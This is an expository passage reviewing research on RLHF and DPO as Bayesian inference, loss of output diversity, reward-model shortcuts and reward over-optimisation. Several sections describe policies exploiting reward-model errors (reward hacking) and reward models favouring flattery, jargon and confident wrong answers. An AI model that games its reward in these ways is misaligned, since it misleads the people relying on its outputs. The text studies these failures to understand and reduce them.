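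The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. RLHF is then a case of variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to minimise its KL divergence from the posterior.

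In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged and makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Suppose an editor accepts each response with these probabilities. If the reference model writes 1,000 drafts, about 700 will be the first response, 200 the second and 100 the third. The editor accepts about 95 drafts of the first response, 74 of the second and all of the third. The accepted drafts follow $\pi^*$, with 35% being the first response, 27% the second and 37% the third. Korbak and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering is another way to approximate the posterior, without further training of the model.

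This reading explains what the KL penalty is for. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also argue that RLHF's success owes more to the divergence than to reward maximisation. They say that reinforcement learning without a divergence term produces degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF.

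The first half of that argument looks weaker now. Yin and colleagues trained without any KL penalty, including in their runs with a reward model, and the models improved on benchmarks. The optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion, and real runs stop long before that. Collapse also may not always be a fault. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a summary may care only about the best one, but they argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

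The sum $Z$ closely resembles the integral $Z_n(W)$ behind the free energy formula:

| | Bayesian account of pre-training | Bayesian reading of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Parameter settings $w$ | Responses $y$ |
| Prior | $\varphi(w)$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ |
| Evidence | $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ | $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ |
| What sharpens the posterior | More examples | A smaller $\beta$ |

### DPO and maximum likelihood

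The formula for $\pi^*$ also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the probability of the third response from 0.1 to 0.373, a log ratio of 1.32, and lowers that of the first from 0.7 to 0.353, a log ratio of −0.68. The log ratios differ by 2, which is the original gap in reward between the two responses.

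Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to skip the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so the $\log Z$ term cancels. As Çağatan and Akgün (2025) set out in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

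The average is over human comparisons, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. This is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and the policy does not need to generate responses during training. The loss is the negative log-probability of the labels, so minimising it is maximum likelihood, the same principle as in pre-training.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that RLHF should end up in the same place under ideal conditions. Their first theorem sets $\beta = 1$ and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It also assumes that reward models and policies cover the same functions, so that every available reward model equals $\log\pi(y)$ for some available policy $\pi$. The argument then takes three steps:

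1. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons gives $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$.
2. The reinforcement learning stage has its optimum at the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$.
3. But $e^{\hat r}$ is just $\hat\pi$, which already adds up to 1, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct fitting would have found.

The second theorem restores the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO then have the same solutions. It also assumes that the network can represent the best of all possible policies, both with and without the reference model. Both theorems assume that every stage of training finds a global optimum and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Swamy and colleagues do not consider the Bradley–Terry assumption reasonable for data pooled from many raters.

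Swamy and colleagues note that a similar argument covers reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on right-or-wrong labels, so the equivalence is not specific to preferences. They also analysed SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human examples to its own samples. With a linear version of the loss, SPIN's average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning, so generating responses during training does not by itself give the model a different objective. In their experiments, though, methods that generated responses during training beat offline DPO. They attribute this to reward models being easier to learn than policies.

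Maximum likelihood can have more than one solution, and the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* states its theorems for sets of optima. If ten policies tie for the best fit to the comparisons, the theorems guarantee that RLHF and direct fitting both have those ten as their optima. They do not determine which of the ten training will find, which is what the loss-and-simplicity account is meant to explain.

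### Limits of the Bayesian reading

In Korbak and colleagues' reading, the prior is over texts, whereas in the pre-training account it is over parameters. The RLHF objective is therefore the same for any two networks that give the same response probabilities on every training prompt, even if one network is far simpler internally.

This does not rule out a simplicity bias in RLHF. The next-token loss has no term for complexity either, and in the Bayesian account of pre-training, the bias comes from volumes of parameter space. RLHF could have a similar bias, but it would have to come from the network and the optimiser, not from the KL penalty.

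The KL penalty favours another kind of simplicity. An efficient code based on the reference model uses $-\log_2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ bits for response $y$, which is about 0.5 bits for the first response in the example and 3.3 for the third. The optimal policy balances reward against this code length, so a response that is unlikely under the reference model needs a higher reward to become as probable as a likely one. Whether being likely under a pre-trained model should count as simplicity is a separate question.

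Treating the reward as evidence is also a problem, because a reward is not the probability of any data, and developers have to choose how to convert it into one. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard way to get a distribution, but only one of several. A developer who wanted to ban curse words could instead give every response containing one a probability of zero and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Human comparisons do not determine which method is right.

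More data also affects RLHF differently from pre-training. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model gives both the same probability. The Bradley–Terry gap in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy chooses A over B 98% of the time. If the developer surveys a million people and again finds 60%, the reward estimate is more certain, but the policy still chooses A 98% of the time. The policy favours A this strongly because of the $\beta$ the developer picked, whereas in pre-training the posterior sharpens because the corpus grows.

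Developers choose $\beta$ by trial and error. Çağatan and Akgün used RLHF with a learned reward model to train models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They found that the right value differed between models even on the same dataset, and that small changes could cause over-optimisation, where the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings. The Bayesian view also does not yet explain why expected reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

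The choice of prior matters in practice. Çağatan and Akgün also replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a prior that treats all strings of tokens alike. With the bonus, none of their 2.8-billion-parameter models beat the supervised model they started from, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than one at which the KL penalty worked well. The smaller model improved with some settings, but it did about as well without the bonus.

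### Loss of diversity after training

The formula for $\pi^*$ usefully describes RLHF only if trained policies come close to $\pi^*$. Their divergence from $\pi^*$ is hard to measure directly in a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. Most of the evidence is about the variety of a model's answers to the same prompt, which is easier to observe.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked this during reinforcement learning. The policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and an existing reward model scored its responses. The entropy of the first token fell with every pass through the data, and the responses grew more alike in both meaning and style. When Tomihari drew several responses per prompt and kept the best, the trained model's lead over the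 starting model shrank as the number of responses grew. Part of the gain therefore came from the model producing more reliably what it could already produce.

Other work suggests that much of the narrowing happens before training uses any reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. They drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity.

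| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from reasoning written by two other models, and Instruct from a broader mix of sources. The reinforcement learning in all three models was RLVR, and for Think and Instruct it had no KL penalty, so the last stage shows little about RLHF. The DPO column is the closest comparison, since DPO aims for the same optimum as RLHF. Instruct lost a lot of diversity during DPO, while Think lost little because it had already lost most of its diversity. RL-Zero's high score comes partly from tasks its rewards did not cover. In creative writing it kept nearly all its variety, but judges preferred its stories to the pre-trained model's only about half the time, compared with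 more than 97% of the time for Think's and Instruct's stories.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses only, 38% of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on instructions that a program could check. Falling diversity therefore overstates how much a model's range of good answers has narrowed, by much more on some tasks than on others.

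Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrow range of answers is already latent in the pre-trained model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, and then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Its answers converged on one image for every subject except hope. Next they added one example per subject to the training data. If the example used that image, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model learned an implausible metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it.

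These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but they matter for RLHF because the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model. If that model compares time to a river in half its answers, $\pi^*$ will too, unless the reward favours something else.

### Why the range of outputs narrows

One explanation is that $\pi^*$ is itself narrow, so that successful training would reduce diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base this on the ratio between two responses under the optimal policy, in which $Z$ cancels:

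$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common setting. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times more probable. When rewards are equal, as for two correct answers in RLVR, the second term vanishes and the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same as under the reference model. If one correct answer starts out 15 times more probable than another, it remains so at every value of $\beta$. In small simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, trained policies behaved as the formula predicts.

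Changing the reward so that the optimal policy would make all good responses equally probable improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. This is evidence that the original target was part of the problem.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite result, proving that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof correctly shows that $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response that the reference model might produce, but a probability of $10^{-43}$ is zero in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. On this view, the KL penalty only works against collapse, and prevents it only if $\beta$ is well chosen.

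Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, judge the target by whether it matches the share of people who hold each preference. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reward model captures this perfectly. At $\beta = 1$, with a reference model that gives the two equal probability, the optimal policy recommends apples 70% of the time. If the reference model instead gives apples a probability of 80%, the figure is 90%. If the probabilities are equal but $\beta$ is 0.25, it is 97%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority view disappears.

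Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus would remove this distortion in theory. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the text stopped reading like natural language. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, was 2,344, compared with 7.24 under standard RLHF. A modified version that considered only natural-sounding responses worked better, reducing the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 in the larger Llama-2-7B. Standard RLHF had therefore produced policies that differed considerably from the reward model's preferences, as the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts, although this does not show that they had reached $\pi^*$.

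Tomihari's explanation concerns the updates made during training. In Pythia 2.8B, the internal representations of different inputs point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 would mean the same direction. When an update raises a token's probability in one context, part of that update therefore raises it in others too. The policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them concentrates its output further on those tokens. The rest of the update can help the policy distinguish contexts, and the theory does not establish which part has the larger effect.

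The two kinds of explanation differ on responses with equal rewards. At the optimum, these responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If one gains at another's expense because the policy happened to sample it more often early on, the training process must be the cause. Both explanations could apply to the same run, since the optimum may be concentrated on a few responses and the proportions may also drift during training.

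In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found one effect of $\beta$ that fits the formula and another that the formula doesn't cover. They trained Llama 3.1 with RLHF, and GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The questions were multiple-choice, so they could calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly in the RLHF runs. As training continued, the models chose the favoured side more and more often, as a one-sided reward should make them do.

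But the models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to, especially when the KL penalty was weaker. They often could no longer recognise which answer expressed the view they had been asked to adopt. Both effects spread to topics absent from training and, with enough training, to answers in the models' own words. For each prompt, the formula for $\pi^*$ depends only on the reference model and the reward for that prompt, so it doesn't explain why training on some questions changes the answers to others. This happens because all the answers come from the same parameters, which the Bayesian reading of RLHF leaves out.

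## Does the reward model learn the simplest account of human preferences?

A reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons by minimising a cross-entropy loss, much as pre-training does with text, so the loss-and-simplicity account should apply here if it applies anywhere in RLHF. The account predicts that reward models will learn shortcuts, simple rules such as "the longer answer is better" that agree with most of the labels. Reward models do rely on such rules, but showing that simplicity is the reason is harder, because people like some of the same features, and a reward model that accurately reproduces their preferences has not taken a shortcut.

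### What the account predicts

Suppose the longer of two answers is the better one in 83% of comparisons, and labelers pick the better answer 73% of the time, about the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another. A rule that always picks the longer answer then predicts 65% of the labels correctly. With well-calibrated probabilities, its loss is 0.646 nats per comparison, against 0.583 for a rule that always picks the better answer. If the quality rule's learning coefficient is higher by 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the length rule has the lower free energy up to about 193,000 comparisons. If the labelers never made mistakes, the losses would be 0.456 and zero, and the switch to the quality rule would come at about 22,000. Noisy labels delay the switch because they shrink the difference in loss without changing the difference in complexity.

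A real reward model can combine the two rules, giving some weight to quality and some to length. The question is then whether it gives length more weight than the labelers did, and whether it does so most when data are scarce or when length and quality are hard to tell apart.

### Measured shortcuts

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares how reward models and people respond to five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to produce pairs in which one answer had more of a single feature and the rest stayed about the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and so did four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

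The reward models' preference for lists mostly reflected people's own. When only one of two answers in the training data used a list, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs. With jargon, a slight preference in the data became a strong one in the reward models. Labelers had chosen the answer with more jargon just 54.4% of the time, yet the models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs.

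A simplicity bias would produce this result if technical words are easier to detect than expertise. But in ordinary answers jargon often comes with detail, and labelers may have been rewarding the detail. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed judges the jargon on its own, the judges liked it less. If two features always occur together in the comparisons, the comparisons cannot show which one people wanted. Something else must then determine which one the reward model learns to reward, and the experiment does not identify what.

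More data of the right kind does weaken the shortcuts. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued. Another remedy is to train on ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in, say, length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) traces reliance on such a feature to its average advantage in the data and its correlation with real quality, and reduces that reliance by adding ties. Both remedies raise the shortcut's loss, which the account predicts should weaken it, although almost any learner would respond to them.

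Length bias can also change direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. An older model could not distinguish correct from wrong answers of similar length, but often chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse on the padded answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. "Shorter is better" is as simple a rule as "longer is better", so simplicity may explain why reward models rely on length, but the data determine whether they prefer longer or shorter answers.

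The same five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one.

Fein and colleagues also tested how simple these biases are inside the network. For each bias, they took the difference between the average activations on answers with and without the feature, and removed that direction from the network's activations. This greatly reduced the biases about length, doubt and answer position, but did not work well for flattery or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. Reward models therefore also learn biases that are not simple in the sense of being captured by one direction, although these biases may still have a low learning coefficient.

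Experiments that vary the model's capacity give better evidence for a simplicity effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studies DPO and similar methods, in which the policy also serves as the reward model. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. This agrees with pre-training experiments in which the complexity penalty was weaker for wider networks.

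Some reward model biases come directly from the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with a deliberate gender bias, and standard reward models reproduced most of it. A more restricted reward model, a weighted sum of scores for separately defined behaviours, reproduced much less. Low loss on biased labels means that the model fits the wrong target well, and in this case the less flexible model was better.

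A reward model is sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Bu and colleagues tried to remove length bias in two ways, by balancing the training data and by splitting the score into a length part and a quality part. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

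### Human preference as a target

Pre-training uses text that has already been written as its target, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons that each record one person's opinion, and it has to summarise many people's opinions in a single score. If 60% of labelers choose answer A over answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A the same score advantage whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. An assistant should behave differently in these two cases, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent the difference.

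Disagreement can also produce patterns that no set of scores fits. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labelers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The scores would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry model does best by giving all three answers the same score, for a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison, when the lowest possible loss is 0.637. Collecting more comparisons does not close this gap. Swamy and colleagues point out that diverse raters often produce such cycles, and suggest models that compare pairs directly instead of scoring each response.

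Developers can treat some disagreement as error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add an allowance $\xi_i$ to each comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \xi_i\big)$$

Training chooses the allowances along with the reward model, but adds a penalty of $c\,|\xi_i|$ to the loss for each. Suppose a labeler chose a response that the reward model scores 4 points below the alternative. The ordinary loss is 4.02. With $c = 0.5$, training sets the allowance to 4, which cancels the gap, and the loss including the penalty is 2.69. The label still affects the reward model, but its gradient is about half as large. This is a trade-off between fit and complexity, since training treats a label as a probable mistake if the reward model can't explain it without much added complexity. The method suits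 careless or malicious labels, but it can't distinguish them from an honest minority view or a correct label that contradicts a shortcut.

Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a poem with a score of 8 is not necessarily better than a medical answer with a score of 3. This doesn't change the optimal policy under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, because that policy depends only on differences in reward for each prompt. But a very large number of reward functions therefore have the same loss, and training picks one of them.

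### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that simplicity, which has looked like a defect so far, is also what makes reward models useful. DPO can learn a policy directly from the comparisons, and under ideal conditions it should reach the same result as RLHF, but in their experiments it did not.

They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat ones written by people. Offline DPO used the human comparisons directly. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both methods used the same loss and settings. The table shows the win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

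| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO after fine-tuning | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. The reward model added no human judgements to those used by offline DPO, so extra judgements cannot explain the advantage of about six points.

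Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations for online DPO's advantage. If online DPO gained simply from having more samples, extra prompts should help, but nearly tripling the prompts added only about half a point. If reward models gained from the variety of summaries in the human data, narrower data should remove the advantage. But when they replaced the human data with pairs generated by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o, a round of online DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

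"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" failed to refute one explanation for why reinforcement learning outperforms offline DPO, which is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, so on this account the reward model needs little data to learn a simple rule for judging. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent. Offline DPO searches the whole set with the same limited data. The evidence that the judging rule is simple is that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of several summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size did.

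If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The team tested two such cases. In one, summaries were only two words long, which makes writing them about as simple as judging them. Offline DPO won 21.9% of the time and online DPO 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model never sees. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post, and could then write the best summary by copying it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

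Both predictions came true, but each test changed more than the relative difficulty of judging. Two-word outputs leave little room for one method to beat another. With ROUGE-L, a reward model cannot work out the hidden references for new posts, so it may have provided little useful training signal. The experiments make a simplicity bias in reward models plausible, but they do not measure the complexity of any rule a reward model learned.

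### When the policy is its own reward model

An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one, as in DPO, uses $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, which is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model. The two can share the same network, data and loss, but the implicit kind usually ranks new responses less accurately. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this explanation.

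Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to generate them reliably. It can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can recognise correct answers perfectly and still produce one only about once in 45 million attempts.

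An experiment confirmed this on a problem where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Pythia-1B learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples as an implicit reward model and 98.0% as an explicit one, but the implicit model generated no valid routes.

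They argue that implicit reward models depend more on a response's exact wording. When training raises the score of an answer in an explicit reward model, it also raises the scores of answers with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. In an implicit reward model, training raises the probability of the particular tokens in the winning answer, so a paraphrase's score may stay the same or fall. Tests with six language models of one to eight billion parameters fit this explanation. Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses, but about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from training.

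This could also account for one of Swamy and colleagues' results. ROUGE-L counts shared words, so a reward model that attends to particular words is at no disadvantage there. But Razin and colleagues measured how accurately reward models rank responses, and Swamy and colleagues measured how good the final policies were, so neither set of results answers the question the other paper studied. Still, changing how the network computes its score can change which solution training finds, which matters for the loss-and-simplicity account. A rule such as "longer answers are better" or "this phrase is good" may be easy for one kind of reward model to learn and hard for the other.

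### How a reward model finds the right feature

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a case simple enough to analyse exactly. An input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the true reward depends on only one weighted combination of them, $u$. A small network has to learn this combination and then how the reward varies with it. The network is trained on noisy numerical rewards, not comparisons, so the theory covers only part of the problem.

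The network's speed in finding $u$ depends on the simplest pattern that connects $u$ to the reward. If the reward tends to rise with $u$, a straight line captures the pattern, so the degree is one. For a reward of $-(u^4 - 6u^2 + 3)$, lines, parabolas and cubics all have zero correlation with the reward, so the simplest pattern has degree four. The required number of samples grows roughly as $d$ for degrees one and two and as $d^{p-1}$ for a higher degree $p$. With $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, degree two would take about a thousand samples and degree four on the order of a billion.

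Higuchi and colleagues show that weighting each sample by the exponential of its reward, as KL-regularised RLHF does with responses, can expose a simpler pattern, which in the example has degree two. The weighting must be mild at first, or a few misleading samples with high rewards will dominate before the network has found the right feature.

The theory supports the prediction that reward models learn simple features first, where "simple" means a low-degree pattern in the data. It doesn't use the learning coefficient or description length. It also shows that simplicity in this sense depends on which responses get the most weight, so a feature that is very hard to detect in ordinary comparisons may become easy to learn once the data concentrate on high-reward responses.

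### Reward over-optimisation

A shortcut that barely reduces a reward model's accuracy on the comparisons can do great damage once a policy trains on the model's scores. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold reward rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off and fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

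For reinforcement learning, their curve has the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, and is back to zero at about 148. Gao's team also found, according to their own summary of the work, that a KL penalty did not change the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. In their setting, the penalty kept the policy from going too far but did not lead it to better responses along the way.

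Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula relates KL divergence to GPT-4-judged win rates for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent win rates from declining.

Gao's team did not find a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The highest true reward grows in proportion to

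$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning is about selection. The best of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A KL divergence of $K$ is enough to pick the best of about $e^K$ responses, so reward grows with $\sqrt{K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and there is no basis for choosing among the rest. Beyond a KL divergence of about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing to work with.

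Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak reward well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy on labels without noise. $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well there, at 0.990, but significantly worse for the larger proxies. The law implies that peak reward rises slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The researchers selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written and trained no policy, so the law has yet to be tested on reinforcement learning itself.

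### Simple rewards or unfamiliar responses?

Over-optimisation could happen because the reward model is too simple, or because the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. It can occur without human disagreement, because Gao's gold model was a single, perfectly consistent judge.

Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model can be accurate on the compared responses but wrong on the policy's own. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a remedy. As the policy changes, the method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses the current policy is likely to write. This significantly improved summarisation and chat without new human labels.

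The success of that remedy also suggests that the reward model is too simple. Given enough data, a reward model that could represent people's preferences exactly would reach the same answer however the comparisons were weighted. Weighting matters when the model can be accurate on some responses only at the expense of others. It can also help for other reasons when data is limited, so its success doesn't prove that the model is too simple.

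Aouad and colleagues separate the two causes more sharply. In their theory, an ideal reward model scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response unlike any in the data gets an average score. If a policy is optimised against this model for too long, the true reward only levels off. The true reward falls only if the reward model gives high scores to responses about which the data provide no good evidence.

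A simple rule can fit the comparisons and still misjudge answers outside their range. Suppose the answers in the comparisons run from 100 to 300 words, and longer ones are better within that range. "Add a point for every 100 words" then fits the data as well as a more complicated rule in which the benefit stops at 300 words. For an answer of 1,000 words, the simple rule gives seven more points than the complicated one. Nobody would notice the difference until a policy started to write such answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had learned a similar rule, which gave high scores to responses containing apologies.

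On this reading, over-optimisation usually requires both a reward model that has learned a simple rule and a policy that has moved away from the data. The rule is harmless while the policy stays near the data. If the policy does move away, the reward model can still prevent over-optimisation by giving unfamiliar responses lower reward estimates. Chen and colleagues add a term that does this for responses that are rare in the data.

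The strength of the KL penalty determines how much the errors matter. In Higuchi and colleagues' model, some of the possible loss of true reward arises because the network can't match the reward exactly. Halving $\beta$ multiplies the bound on that part by about 3.4 if training weights the samples by their observed rewards and the reward has an ordinary rounded peak. If the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead, and the network uses four independent directions, the bound grows by a factor of 8. Both figures leave out a term that also depends on $\beta$ and measures how well the data cover the policy's responses. Actual losses may be much smaller than the bounds.

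Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on such feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. The new comparisons correct a rule that fails on the policy's latest responses, but the next reward model can still learn another simple rule that fits the enlarged dataset and fails somewhere else.

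## Does reinforcement learning trade reward against simplicity?

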